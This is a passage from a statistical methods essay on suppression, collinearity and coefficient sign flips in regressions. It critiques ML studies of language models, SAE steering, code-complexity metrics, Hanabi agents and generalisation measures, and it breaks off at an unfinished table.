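If predictability is held fixed, "pick up" can become more common only if "pick" without "up" becomes more common in the same proportion. The coefficient for phrase frequency at fixed predictability is therefore also the coefficient for the verb's other uses. A coefficient near zero means that scaling up both counts together makes no detectable difference to the score.

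A theory about repeated exposure to the phrase is probably about what happens when "pick up" becomes more common and the other uses of "pick" stay the same. F and P then rise together, so the predicted change is b_F + b_P. In Whisper's decoder this sum is clearly negative, because predictability's coefficient is about fifteen times as large as frequency's and the two predictors cover similar ranges on the log scale. On this reading the subword result fits the storage hypothesis, and the sign of frequency's own coefficient hardly matters. The result is still an association between counts and scores, since nobody changed how often a model heard the phrase.

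A comparison of this kind also requires the two models to differ only in the added predictor, and here they seem to differ in other ways. With a VIF of 1.10, adding the second predictor should widen the intervals by about 5%, but in the Whisper subword results the joint intervals are 1.6 to 2.1 times as wide as the single-predictor ones. Predictability's coefficient in the decoder also nearly doubles, whereas the correlations imply a rise of about 5%. The interaction term is one known difference between the models, but it seems unlikely to explain all of this. A difference in how the predictors were scaled would produce a similar pattern. Rescaling cannot change a sign, so the signs can still be compared, but the sizes of the coefficients should not be compared directly.

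### Recomputing the ten conditions

Houghton and colleagues screen ten combinations of model and probe for sign flips by comparing the correlation between the two predictors with the ratio of the predictors' correlations with the score. Three combinations, all in Whisper, meet the condition for a flip. The table gives the correlations for these three and the standardised coefficients calculated from them with the two-predictor formula.

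| Model and probe | Correlation, frequency | Correlation, predictability | Coefficient, frequency | Coefficient, predictability | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, preposition | −0.338 | −0.539 | −0.176 | −0.480 | No |
| OLMo, subword | −0.294 | −0.438 | −0.165 | −0.382 | No |
| BabyLM 125M, preposition | −0.287 | −0.159 | −0.264 | −0.093 | No |
| BabyLM 125M, subword | −0.212 | −0.057 | −0.211 | −0.004 | No |
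| BabyLM 350M, preposition | −0.297 | −0.100 | −0.290 | −0.027 | No |
| BabyLM 1.3B, preposition | −0.316 | −0.119 | −0.305 | −0.042 | No |
| Whisper encoder, preposition | +0.013 | −0.017 | +0.020 | −0.023 | Yes |
| Whisper encoder, subword | +0.039 | −0.018 | +0.049 | −0.033 | Yes |
| Whisper decoder, preposition | −0.079 | −0.193 | −0.022 | −0.186 | No |
| Whisper decoder, subword | −0.022 | −0.129 | +0.019 | −0.135 | Yes |

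The sign flips only for the subword probe on the decoder. In both encoder rows, every coefficient has the same sign as its correlation, so the paper's "sign flip" label is wrong for those rows.

The mistake comes from applying the inequality when the predictors' correlations with the outcome have opposite signs. Friedman and Wall's analysis, as Nazifi and Fadishei describe it, assumes that both correlations are positive, though it works equally well when both are negative. In the encoder, frequency's correlation is positive and predictability's is negative, so their ratio is negative and any positive correlation between the predictors exceeds it. But when the signs are opposite and the predictors are positively correlated, the formula can only move the two coefficients further from zero. Reversing the scoring of one predictor, as in the earlier statement of the condition, or simply computing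 the coefficients avoids the mistake.

Houghton and colleagues reject suppression in the encoder because frequency is positive both alone and in the joint model, which leaves "nothing to suppress". They are right about the sign but overlook the size of the coefficients. In the subword encoder, frequency's coefficient rises from 0.09 alone to 0.19 in the joint model, and predictability's goes from −0.04 to −0.14. Both grow in magnitude, which is reciprocal suppression. By the formula, the overlap between the predictors increases frequency's coefficient by about a quarter and predictability's by about four-fifths, so the rest of the growth must have another source, such as the mismatch between the models.

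When predictability is the only predictor, its interval in the subword encoder is [−0.09, 0.01], which includes zero. In the joint model with frequency, the interval is [−0.23, −0.04], which excludes zero. Houghton and colleagues count this as a replication of predictability's negative effect. It may well be one, but the evidence meets their threshold only when the regression includes frequency.

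Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) discuss a medical example with the same arrangement of signs in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*. Adult blood pressure has a weak negative correlation with birth weight. Adult weight correlates positively with both, so adjusting for it makes birth weight's coefficient more negative. Whether the adjusted coefficient is better depends on whether birth weight affects blood pressure partly through adult weight, and we can't tell this from the three correlations.

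### Predictability and model size

A second reversed sign, in the text models, bears on one of the paper's main conclusions. With the subword probe, the joint coefficients for predictability are as follows:

| Model | Frequency | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | −0.76 | −0.09 [−0.25, 0.07] |
| BabyLM 350M | −0.71 | −0.87 [−1.05, −0.68] |
| BabyLM 1.3B | −0.84 | +0.14 [0.04, 0.25] |
| OLMo-3 7B | −0.84 | −2.00 [−2.10, −1.91] |

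Houghton and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to predictability emerges in larger models, although they say it is unclear whether model size or the amount of training data is responsible. The coefficient for the 1.3B model, the largest of the BabyLMs, has the opposite sign from the one that conclusion implies.

They exclude the 350M and 1.3B subword results from their screening because predictability's correlation with the score is "already near zero" there, which they call a distinct phenomenon. The 1.3B result, however, shows the pattern of classical suppression. A correlation of exactly zero would guarantee suppression, according to *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, a correction to Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe.

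The size of the coefficient also fits. If predictability had zero correlation with the score, its coefficient would be the negative of the correlation between the predictors times frequency's coefficient, or −0.251 × −0.84 = +0.21. The reported value is +0.14, and its interval includes 0.21. The result can therefore be explained without supposing that the 1.3B model treats predictable phrases as less of a unit. Predictable phrases tend to be frequent, and frequent phrases have lower scores. Since predictable phrases don't have lower scores overall, the more predictable ones must score slightly higher among phrases of equal frequency.

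For the 350M model, the same calculation gives +0.18, but the reported coefficient is −0.87. The reported coefficients imply that predictability alone should lower the score by about one logit per standard deviation, which is hard to describe as near zero. The paper also describes predictability's effects in the BabyLMs as "absent or positive", so the −0.87 conflicts with two other statements and may be an error.

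Neither way of reading the 1.3B result supports a trend with size. Predictability has almost no association with the score on its own, and a positive association when frequency is also in the regression. The preposition probe shows no trend among the BabyLMs either, where the correlations with predictability are −0.159, −0.100 and −0.119 from the smallest model to the largest. These correlations are better than the coefficients for comparing models, because each probe's logits have their own scale.

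The claim therefore rests largely on the contrast between OLMo and the BabyLMs, and OLMo differs from them in training data and tokeniser as well as size. Even among the BabyLMs, larger models were not always better. The 350M model had a worse validation perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the 125M model, 18.86 against 16.81, probably because of its lower learning rate.

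The interaction between predictability and frequency also complicates the comparison. It is −0.30 in the 125M model, so the predictability coefficient of −0.09 applies only to phrases of average frequency. The coefficient is −0.39 for phrases one standard deviation above average frequency and +0.21 for phrases one standard deviation below. Because the effect changes sign within the data, "absent" describes it poorly.

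Houghton and colleagues also found that, with the preposition probe, predictability starts to make a difference at earlier layers in OLMo and the 1.3B model than in the smaller ones. They fitted these curves for one predictor at a time, so suppression between predictability and frequency cannot have produced the pattern. But the curves for predictability also include whatever it shares with frequency, and frequency is strongly related to the score in every text model. The curves therefore can't show that larger models are more sensitive to predictability itself.

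Linguists know problems like these well. In *Strategies for addressing collinearity in multivariate linguistic data*, Tomaschek, Hendrix and Baayen warn that correlated predictors can get coefficients that make no theoretical sense, and they survey alternatives such as random forests.

### Word frequency and context during training

A much larger study reports both correlations and joint coefficients throughout, and treats them as answering different questions. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 snapshots of language models at different points in training. The outcome was the log-probability that a model assigned to a word in a sentence, for about 78,000 words. They predicted it from three quantities: how common the word is (its unigram probability), how likely it is given the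 four words before it (its 5-gram probability), and how similar in meaning it is to the preceding context.

They first computed each predictor's correlation with the model's log-probability. Then they put all three predictors into one regression, with every variable standardised, to test whether models are sensitive to each one after accounting for the other two.

The semantic measure is a case where this comparison works well. Michaelov and colleagues computed similarity from two sets of word vectors, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The Common Crawl version had a clearly higher correlation with the models' predictions, but it also overlapped much more with word frequency (0.67 to 0.69, against 0.34 to 0.35 for the Wikipedia version). Most of the difference between the versions disappeared once the regression included the unigram and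 5-gram probabilities. A researcher choosing on correlations alone would have preferred the Common Crawl version largely because it overlapped with frequency, which is easy to measure directly.

Early in training, the coefficient for 5-gram probability dips slightly below zero as the one for unigram probability rises steeply. Word frequency dominates the models' predictions at this stage, and at its peak the three predictors together explain 86% to 98% of the variance. A word's 5-gram probability partly reflects how common the word is, so if a model used frequency alone, 5-gram probability would still correlate with its predictions but have a coefficient near zero. The correlation only has to be a little weaker than this overlap implies for the coefficient to be slightly negative, so the dip does not mean that young models avoid words that fit their context.

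This dip is less likely to be a chance result of sampling than the reversal in Whisper is, because the regressions use tens of thousands of words and Michaelov and colleagues found very similar patterns across random seeds, architectures and training corpora. But they plot the correlations and coefficients without tabulating them, so readers cannot check them with the kind of recomputation that exposed the encoder error in the phrasal-verb study.

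One of their interpretations goes further than a joint coefficient can support. Late in training, unigram probability still has a positive coefficient when 5-gram probability is in the same regression, and they infer that models over-predict common words relative to the words' 5-gram probability. But the 5-gram probability is an estimate. If a five-word sequence never occurs in the corpus, the method falls back on shorter sequences with a fixed penalty, and the result can be far from the word's true probability in that context. Word frequency could then help correct the estimate, so even a model with perfectly calibrated predictions could show a positive unigram coefficient. To establish over-prediction, one would have to compare the probabilities that models assign to common words with how often those words occur in such contexts.

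## Which metric gets the credit when two measure nearly the same thing?

Frequency and predictability overlapped only modestly in the phrasal-verb study. Two of the three metrics in *Look Before You Steer*, by Khan, Channawar and colleagues, probably overlap far more, because they summarise the same list of numbers.

### The steering study

Khan and colleagues wanted to predict, before any steering, how strongly they would have to steer an SAE feature to make a model refuse more requests. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector the SAE uses to write that feature back into the activations. Steering adds α times this vector to the activations at one layer. The outcome is the logarithm of the smallest α that raises the refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They tried only eight positive values of α, from 0.25 to 20.

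The three metrics are:

- **Maximum cosine similarity:** how closely the feature's direction aligns with its nearest neighbour in the dictionary.
- **Neighbour density:** the average of the same similarity over the 50 nearest neighbours.
- **Co-activation:** the average correlation between the feature's activity and that of the features most active alongside it, on 99 prompts.

Density is the average of 50 cosines, and maximum cosine is the largest of them. The paper doesn't report how strongly the two metrics correlate. Khan and colleagues expected both to predict steering because a push along one direction also pushes along its neighbours. If the neighbours promote refusal too, a smaller push is enough.

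The strongest results come from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Khan and colleagues took the 300 features whose activity was most specific to safety-related prompts and kept the 75 that measurably changed the model's output. Of these, 73 reached the refusal threshold. Across those 73, the required α had a rank correlation of −0.546 with density and −0.490 with maximum cosine, so features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less steering.

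Neither metric consistently has the stronger correlation. The paper reports correlations for eight combinations of model, layer and dictionary in the Gemma and Llama families. Among features that reached the threshold, density has the stronger correlation in four combinations and maximum cosine in the other four. The order reverses in three of the eight when features that never reached the threshold are included as ties at the top of the scale.

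### Leaving one metric out

To see what each metric contributes, Khan and colleagues fitted a regression with all three metrics, then refitted it once without density and once without maximum cosine. They scored each version by cross-validated R², which measures how well the regression predicts on features it was not fitted to. This score is negative if the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

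| Model and layer | Features | All three metrics | Without density | Without maximum cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.075 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 | 0.047 | −0.045 | 0.109 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | 89 | −0.005 | −0.048 | 0.022 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 | 0.025 | −0.028 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.698 | −0.607 | −0.742 |

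In the 9B model at layer 20, removing density from the regression makes prediction worse and removing maximum cosine makes it better, even though the two metrics have similar correlations with the outcome. Removing a metric measures only its unique contribution. Density contains most of the same information as maximum cosine, so the regression loses little when maximum cosine is removed, and it has one fewer coefficient to estimate. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that density matters and maximum cosine does harm. If the two metrics were exact copies, removing either one would not make prediction worse, and the test would show no contribution from either.

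How unevenly the regression splits credit between the two metrics depends on their overlap, which is unreported. A rank correlation is an ordinary correlation between ranks, so the two-metric formula applies to a regression on ranks. The table uses the two correlations from the 9B model, with signs reversed so that a higher outcome means easier steering, and three assumed values for the overlap.

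| Correlation between the metrics | Coefficient, density | Coefficient, maximum cosine | Unique contribution, density | Unique contribution, maximum cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.40 | +0.21 | 0.081 | 0.023 |
| 0.85 | +0.47 | +0.09 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| 0.95 | +0.83 | −0.29 | 0.067 | 0.008 |

In every row, density alone explains 30% of the variance in ranks and maximum cosine alone explains 24%. But the coefficient of maximum cosine ranges from clearly positive to clearly negative across the rows, changing sign at an overlap of 0.90.

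Seventy-three features are too few to rank the two metrics. For the overlaps in the table, a test of the difference between 0.546 and 0.490 gives a z-score between 0.7 and 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The leave-one-out results don't rank the metrics either. Dropping a useless predictor from a regression on 73 cases should raise the out-of-sample R² by about 0.014 on average, with random variation of similar size, so a rise of 0.028 is not unusual. The gap between the two reduced regressions is 0.081, and I estimate its standard error at roughly 0.06.

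Density comes out ahead in four of the five rows, and maximum cosine in the fifth. This slightly favours density as the one metric to keep, but three of its four rows come from the same 2B model. These results don't show that maximum cosine is unrelated to steering.

The low R² values are a further problem. Khan and colleagues attribute them to the coarse grid of α values, but the rank correlations use the same grid. If the relationship were linear with a correlation near 0.5, cross-validated R² should be around 0.2. More likely, the relationship is not linear in the logarithm of α, or a few features dominate the squared error. Either way, the table compares versions of a regression that predicts very little. The three metrics were much better at separating easy features from hard ones, with an AUC of 0.82 in the 9B model at layer 20, so removing metrics from that classifier would have been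 a more informative test.

Khan and colleagues also compare the metrics with a behavioural measure that takes little compute, the change in refusal rate at α = 1. With the larger dictionary, this change had a rank correlation of −0.339 with the outcome, against −0.435 for density. This suggests that density is the better predictor when each is used alone. They take this as a sign that geometry provides information beyond the behavioural measure, but testing that would require a regression that includes both density and the behavioural measure.

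### Co-activation and the silent features

In the 9B model at layer 20, co-activation had a rank correlation of +0.328 with the outcome (p = 0.004), but the metric mostly separated features that fired from features that did not. Of the 75 features, 59 never fired on the 99 prompts, so their co-activation was zero by construction. Among the 16 that fired, Khan and colleagues found no significant relationship between co-activation and the outcome (p = 0.38).

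The paper is right that co-activation, computed this way, is not a reliable predictor. Its stronger claim, that co-activation carries no independent signal once sparsity is accounted for, needs more data, because with 16 features a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only about one time in five.

The difference between silent and active features might also be real. Whether a feature fires on harmful requests could itself predict how hard it is to steer. If so, the regression should include it as a separate variable from co-activation among the features that fire. It is unclear why so many features were silent, since the selection step favoured features that fire on prompts from the same pool.

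### Two noisy measures of one property

Density and maximum cosine may both be imperfect measures of how far pushing on one feature also pushes the model towards refusal. Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easily steered features aligned about 3.4 times as closely with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones. A regression can make two metrics look very unequal as predictors if they measure the same property with different amounts of error.

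A metric's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the property it measures, with the rest being error. Suppose metrics A and B both measure a property that correlates 0.60 with the outcome. A has a reliability of 0.9 and B of 0.6, and their errors are independent of each other and of the outcome. The correlations are then:

- A with the outcome: 0.60 × √0.9 = 0.57
- B with the outcome: 0.60 × √0.6 = 0.46
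- A with B: √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.73

Write a and b for the two reliabilities and ρ for the property's correlation with the outcome. Putting these correlations into the two-metric formula gives

β_A = ρ√a(1 − b) / (1 − ab) = 0.495

β_B = ρ√b(1 − a) / (1 − ab) = 0.101

A's correlation with the outcome is 1.2 times B's, but its coefficient is 4.9 times as large and its unique contribution 24 times as large (0.113 against 0.005). B measures the same property as A, only less precisely, but someone who ranked the metrics by coefficient might wrongly decide that what B measures hardly matters.

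*Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* gives the rule of thumb that a small regression coefficient with a large structure coefficient suggests collinearity, and the reverse suggests suppression. B has a small regression coefficient and a structure coefficient of 0.81, which suggests collinearity.

This set-up cannot produce a negative coefficient in the population. If ρ is positive and both reliabilities are between 0 and 1, every factor in the formula for β_B is positive. B's coefficient would be negative only if r_By were smaller than r_Ay × r_AB, but that product equals a × r_By, which is always smaller than r_By. With more than two metrics of the same property, each coefficient is proportional to √a/(1 − a), where a is now that metric's own reliability, so it is also positive.

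A small sample can still give a negative estimate by chance. But if a coefficient stays negative in large samples and on fresh data, independent measurement error cannot be the reason. Such error could not have produced the correlations in the running example (0.50, 0.30 and 0.80), because A would need a reliability of 1.33, and the maximum is 1.

A stable sign flip may occur because the two metrics' errors are correlated. If A has a reliability of 0.9 and B has 0.6, B's coefficient turns negative once the errors correlate above 0.41. This is plausible when both metrics are computed from the same prompts, since unusual prompts can distort both in the same direction. The flip could also occur because B shares a source of irrelevant variation with A, or because B measures a second property that reduces the behaviour.

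### False claims of added value

Measurement error also makes redundant metrics look useful. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days and have no other connection. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation between them. Controlling only for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, leaves a correlation of 0.33. Ice cream sales appeared to add predictive value in 92% of 10,000 simulations of 120 days each.

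More data makes the error more likely. As the sample grows, the standard error of the leftover association shrinks but the association itself does not, so the association eventually becomes statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false positive rate of 25% for 30,000 cases, even when reliability is 0.8 and the correlations are only 0.2.

In the example with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the conclusion would depend on the number of rows. With 73 rows, A would usually be significant and B would not, so a researcher might wrongly report that only A matters. With about 1,100 rows, B would also be significant four times out of five, and the researcher might report, also wrongly, that A and B capture two separate properties.

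The first mistake resembles what Westfall and Yarkoni call the "mine is better" argument, in which a new measure is significant and the old one is not. That pattern can occur more than half the time even when the two properties are equally related to the outcome. The right procedure is to test directly whether one is more strongly related to the outcome than the other. They call the second mistake the argument for separable constructs. If two measures of one property each have a reliability of 0.8, and the property correlates 0.5 with the outcome, both coefficients are significant more than 65% of the time with 300 cases.

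Software metrics offer a possible example. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) tested 52 measures of code complexity and found that 42 had no signal beyond code size. Two of the rest, Halstead N and Halstead V, kept only a weak association after controlling for size. Both largely measure program size themselves, so the remaining association may only reflect an imperfect size control. If the study had controlled for Halstead V first, code size might have added little.

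Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, which relates the outcome to the underlying properties and estimates the measurement error explicitly. They tried it on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires, using both questionnaires to predict 60 kinds of behaviour. Three traits appear in both questionnaires, in versions that psychologists consider essentially identical. Both versions of a trait often seemed to predict a behaviour independently in ordinary regressions, but almost never in the structural models. When there is only one measure of each property, Westfall and Yarkoni advise repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities.

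Researchers can estimate the reliability of a metric computed from prompts by computing it on two halves of the prompts, correlating the results, and adjusting for the smaller number of prompts in each half. If A and B have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, dividing their correlation by √(0.9 × 0.6) gives 1.0. This indicates that they measure the same property, so they have no separate effects to estimate. The check assumes that the errors in A and B are independent, so the two metrics should be computed on different prompts.

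### Commonality analysis

Commonality analysis splits R² into the part unique to each metric and the parts that metrics share. For two metrics, the shared part is the sum of their separate R² values minus the R² of the model that includes both. In the running example, this is 0.250 + 0.090 − 0.278 = 0.062. The table also includes the noisy measures and two forms of suppression discussed earlier.

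| Example | Unique to A | Unique to B | Shared | Total R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.188 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.278 |
| Two noisy measures | 0.113 | 0.005 | 0.211 | 0.329 |
| Classical suppression | 0.391 | 0.141 | −0.141 | 0.391 |
| Reciprocal suppression | 0.458 | 0.298 | −0.208 | 0.548 |

Almost two-thirds of R² is shared between the two noisy measures, and saying so describes them much better than ranking them by coefficient. *Association between Personality Traits and Sleep Quality in Young Korean Women* reports a similar split. Its five personality traits explained 5% of the variance in sleep quality, and 62% of that was shared. Conscientiousness correlated with sleep quality but had no significant coefficient because its unique contribution, measured by commonality analysis, was only 0.001.

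A negative shared part means that the metrics explain more variance together than the sum of what each explains alone. This is a sign of suppression, and the negative value can't be read as an amount of variance. *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* found that every shared term involving gender was negative, which agreed with its earlier finding that gender acted as a suppressor.

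A sign flip can still occur when the shared part is positive. With two metrics, the shared part is negative exactly when Velicer's definition of suppression applies, so commonality analysis misses the sign flip in the running example, just as that definition does.

Commonality analysis suits metrics that come from similar computations. *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses* used three indices of text similarity, all computed by related algorithms from the same survey items. For items about leadership, one index had a coefficient of +0.84, which fell to −0.10 when the other two were added to the regression. For items about motivation, the same index's coefficient changed from −1.35 to +0.27. The study used commonality analysis because, according to the paper, such coefficients are hard to interpret.

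The output becomes hard to read with many metrics, since three metrics give 7 parts and ten give 1,023. The method also doesn't determine which metric should get the credit for a shared part. Shapley averaging splits the shared part by a fixed rule, which for two metrics means half each.

### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Another common response to collinearity is to penalise large coefficients. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared coefficients and lasso adds one on their absolute values. Elastic net uses both. With a mixing weight m between 0 and 1, all three minimise

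½ × mean squared error + λ × Σ [ (1 − m)/2 × β² + m × |β| ]

Setting m = 0 gives ridge and m = 1 gives lasso, while λ sets the strength of the penalty. *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* (2013) explains that a larger λ shrinks the coefficients more and makes them more robust to collinearity. They vary less from sample to sample, but this does not make them a better measure of importance.

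If two metrics were exact copies, ridge would give each half the weight. Lasso would have no unique solution, because every way of splitting the weight between them has the same penalty. When two metrics are very similar but not identical, lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps. *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques* (2025) gives the usual advice to prefer elastic net for correlated predictors, on the grounds that it chooses both while lasso chooses only one.

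That advice does not always hold. In the running example, ridge gives these coefficients:

| λ | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.72 | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | +0.54 | −0.12 |
| 0.33 | +0.38 | 0 |
| 1.00 | +0.23 | +0.06 |

The sign of B's coefficient now depends on λ. Researchers usually choose λ to get the best predictions, so the sign partly reflects that choice. Lasso gives B a negative coefficient when λ is below about 0.06 and drops B above that. Elastic net with m = 0.5 does the same, but the change occurs at about 0.09, so above that value it does not keep both metrics either.

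Penalties make unexpected signs rarer. In one test setting in *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models* (2021), 16% of the coefficients of interest were negative in plain logistic regression, against 1% or less with each of the three penalties. This helps if the negative signs came from sampling error. But B's coefficient of −0.28 correctly describes its association with the outcome when the other predictors are held fixed, and a strong enough penalty would remove that negative sign too.

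In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used elastic net to find out what makes it hard for language models to predict the final values of a program's variables. The predictors in the regression were nine measures of the program's complexity, such as the number of lines and the depth of nested loops. Because these measures are highly correlated, Thimmaiah and colleagues first applied partial least squares, which combines the predictors into a few weighted sums that covary with the outcome. They then fitted the elastic net and treated the size of each coefficient as that measure's importance.

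Each coefficient is the percentage change in the odds of a correct answer when a measure rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile with the others held fixed. For the model QwQ 32B on randomly generated programs, with no formal rules in the prompt, eight of the nine coefficients are decreases of between 24% and 33%. Values this similar would be expected if the method spreads credit over overlapping measures. They don't show that each measure would have that effect if the others really stayed the same.

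Thimmaiah and colleagues report that the number of executed assignments is the strongest predictor on the generated programs, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro in one condition, where the number of execution steps is strongest. But a program that runs for more steps will usually execute more assignments. The figures for the two measures never differ by more than two percentage points across the nine combinations of model and condition, and in the exception they are −26% for steps and −25% for assignments. The tables give no measure of uncertainty, so such small differences cannot establish which measure is the stronger predictor.

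Thimmaiah and colleagues' justification for elastic net is also weaker than it looks, because they describe applying its penalties to the output of partial least squares. They say that the lasso part removes irrelevant predictors and the ridge part deals with correlated ones. Applied to that output, lasso would remove whole combinations of measures instead of single measures. Ridge would have no correlation to deal with, because the standard form of partial least squares already makes the combinations uncorrelated. The results give more support to the claim that complexity in general makes programs harder than to the claim that one kind of complexity matters most.

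### One metric at a time

For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) asked 241 people to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with two AI agents each and rate them as teammates. They tried to predict the ratings from eleven metrics, ten of which they could compute without human players. A regression on all the metrics together was unstable, so they fitted a separate regression for each one.

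They had considered dropping metrics with a high VIF, but decided against it because they wanted to learn about every metric. They had also considered ridge regression, but found it hard to choose a penalty because the coefficients for obviously bad moves were 10 to 100 times as large as the others. That difference comes largely from the units, since such moves are so rare that a frequency of 0.01 is already high. Dividing each metric by its standard deviation before fitting would have removed most of it.

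The small number of agents was a more basic obstacle. Siu and colleagues used each agent's average for the ten AI-only metrics, and participants played with only eight agents. Those ten columns therefore have at most eight distinct rows, enough to identify at most seven coefficients and an intercept. The regression on all the metrics has no unique solution, however many people take part. Ridge regression would return an answer, but its penalty would determine how the credit was divided. The single-metric regressions also treat hundreds of ratings as independent evidence about eight agents, which makes their p-values too small.

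Using one metric at a time is a reasonable way to test how well each metric predicts alone. An agent's average score with a copy of itself correlated more strongly with the ratings (0.45) than its score with the human players did (0.35). But these results depend heavily on one agent, which played at random. Without it, the two correlations fall to 0.17 and 0.20, reversing their order, and the correlation for the variety of an agent's moves changes from −0.09 to +0.30. A single-metric regression avoids collinearity, but the sign of its coefficient can still depend on which cases are included.

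Siu and colleagues also suggest that their results could help set the weights of these metrics in a reward for training agents. Single-metric slopes are a poor guide to those weights. If several metrics reflect the same underlying skill, adding up their separate slopes counts that skill several times. The slopes also come from differences between existing agents, which may not predict the effect of changing an agent's behaviour through training. They write, for example, that discarding a playable card 1% more often "causes" a drop of 9 points in the rating. This treats a correlation as an effect. It also extrapolates well beyond the data, because no agent except the random player made that mistake on more than about 0.5% of its turns.

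## Does a negative coefficient refute a metric?

When a theory predicts a positive coefficient for a metric, a negative estimate looks like evidence against the metric. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, reason this way about image classifiers. Their outcome is the generalisation gap, a network's loss (prediction error) on test data minus its loss on training data. They regress the gap on one measure of sharpness and one of complexity. In theory, both should increase it.

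### Earlier studies of single measures

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 measures one at a time. They scored each measure by how well it ranked the networks by generalisation gap, from −1 for a reversed ranking to +1 for a perfect one. One sharpness measure scored 0.48. A complexity measure built from the spectral norms of the layers scored −0.54, so networks with higher measured complexity tended to have smaller gaps.

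The sign is wrong even with no other metric in the regression, yet the spectral measure still carries information about the gap. On a second score that ignores direction, it ranked first among the five norm-based measures that Jiang and colleagues compared, mostly because it tracks network depth. Someone who only wants to forecast the gap could reverse the measure's sign and use it, but it is poor evidence for the theory that more complex networks generalise worse.

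Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that such average scores hide failures. They compared networks that differed in one training setting, such as depth, and checked whether each of 24 measures predicted which network would have the larger generalization gap. Each measure was wrong on all random seeds for at least one change of setting, so rejecting every measure that ever gets a direction wrong would mean rejecting all 24.

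Jiang and colleagues had also found that removing the weight norm from their sharpness measures made little difference, which suggested that complexity adds nothing to sharpness. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the fixed formula for combining sharpness and complexity lost information, so they entered the two as separate predictors.

### The sixteen pairs

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the network's weights change. Cheng and colleagues use four versions, all scaled to the size of the weights:

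- **Hessian trace:** the total curvature of the loss at the trained weights, added up over all directions. (The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.)
- **Hessian top eigenvalue:** the curvature in the most curved direction.
- **Finite-scale trace:** the average rise in loss when random noise shifts every weight, typically by about half its size.
- **Finite-scale top eigenvalue:** a similar measure for the worst direction they could find.

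They also use four measures of complexity:

- **Parameter norm:** the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- **Function norm:** the overall size of the network's outputs, before conversion to probabilities, on a fixed set of inputs.
- **Path norm:** the product of the weights along each path from input to output, squared, summed over all paths and square-rooted.
- **Spectral norm:** the product, over all layers, of the most that each layer can stretch its input.

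The theoretical motivation is a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee about the average loss of randomly perturbed copies of a network. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

average test loss ≤ average training loss + √[ (KL + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m ]

The KL term represents complexity by measuring how far training has moved the distribution of networks from one chosen in advance. The average training loss of the perturbed copies is roughly the original training loss plus a multiple of the Hessian trace, which measures sharpness. An increase in either complexity or sharpness raises the bound.

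For each pair of metrics, Cheng and colleagues report R² and the signs of the two coefficients, but not their sizes or standard errors. If either sign is negative, they classify the pair as "directionally inconsistent with two-factor view", whatever its R². They take this to mean that the metrics represent sharpness and complexity poorly in that setting, which is milder than rejecting the theory.

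### The signs on VGG13

One setting consists of 34 copies of VGG13, a convolutional network, trained by stochastic gradient descent with different hyperparameters on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Six of the sixteen pairs have a negative coefficient. The single-metric regressions in the paper's appendix show which of these are sign flips.

On their own, the Hessian trace and the top eigenvalue are negatively related to the gap, but only weakly (R² is 0.01 for the trace and rounds to zero for the eigenvalue). The other six metrics are positively related to it. The trace and the top eigenvalue account for four of the six negative coefficients, since each has one when regressed alongside path norm and another alongside spectral norm. These four did not flip sign, because both metrics were negatively related to the gap on their own.

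The other two negative coefficients belong to spectral norm, whose coefficient is positive when it is the only predictor (R² = 0.16) but negative when it is paired with either finite-scale sharpness metric. These are sign flips, though very small ones. Adding spectral norm to the finite-scale trace raises R² from 0.82 to 0.83, and adding it to the finite-scale top eigenvalue leaves R² at 0.58.

The rule misses four more sign flips because the coefficients end up with the predicted sign. The coefficients on the trace and the top eigenvalue both change from negative to positive when the regression also includes either function norm or parameter norm.

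The published R² values are enough to estimate how certain the sign of each coefficient is. With 34 networks and two predictors, the squared t-statistic for the trace is 31 times the increase in R² from adding the trace, divided by the fraction of variance that the two predictors together leave unexplained.

| Complexity metric beside the trace | Its R² alone | R² of the pair | Sign of the trace | Approximate t of the trace |
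|---|---|---|---|---|
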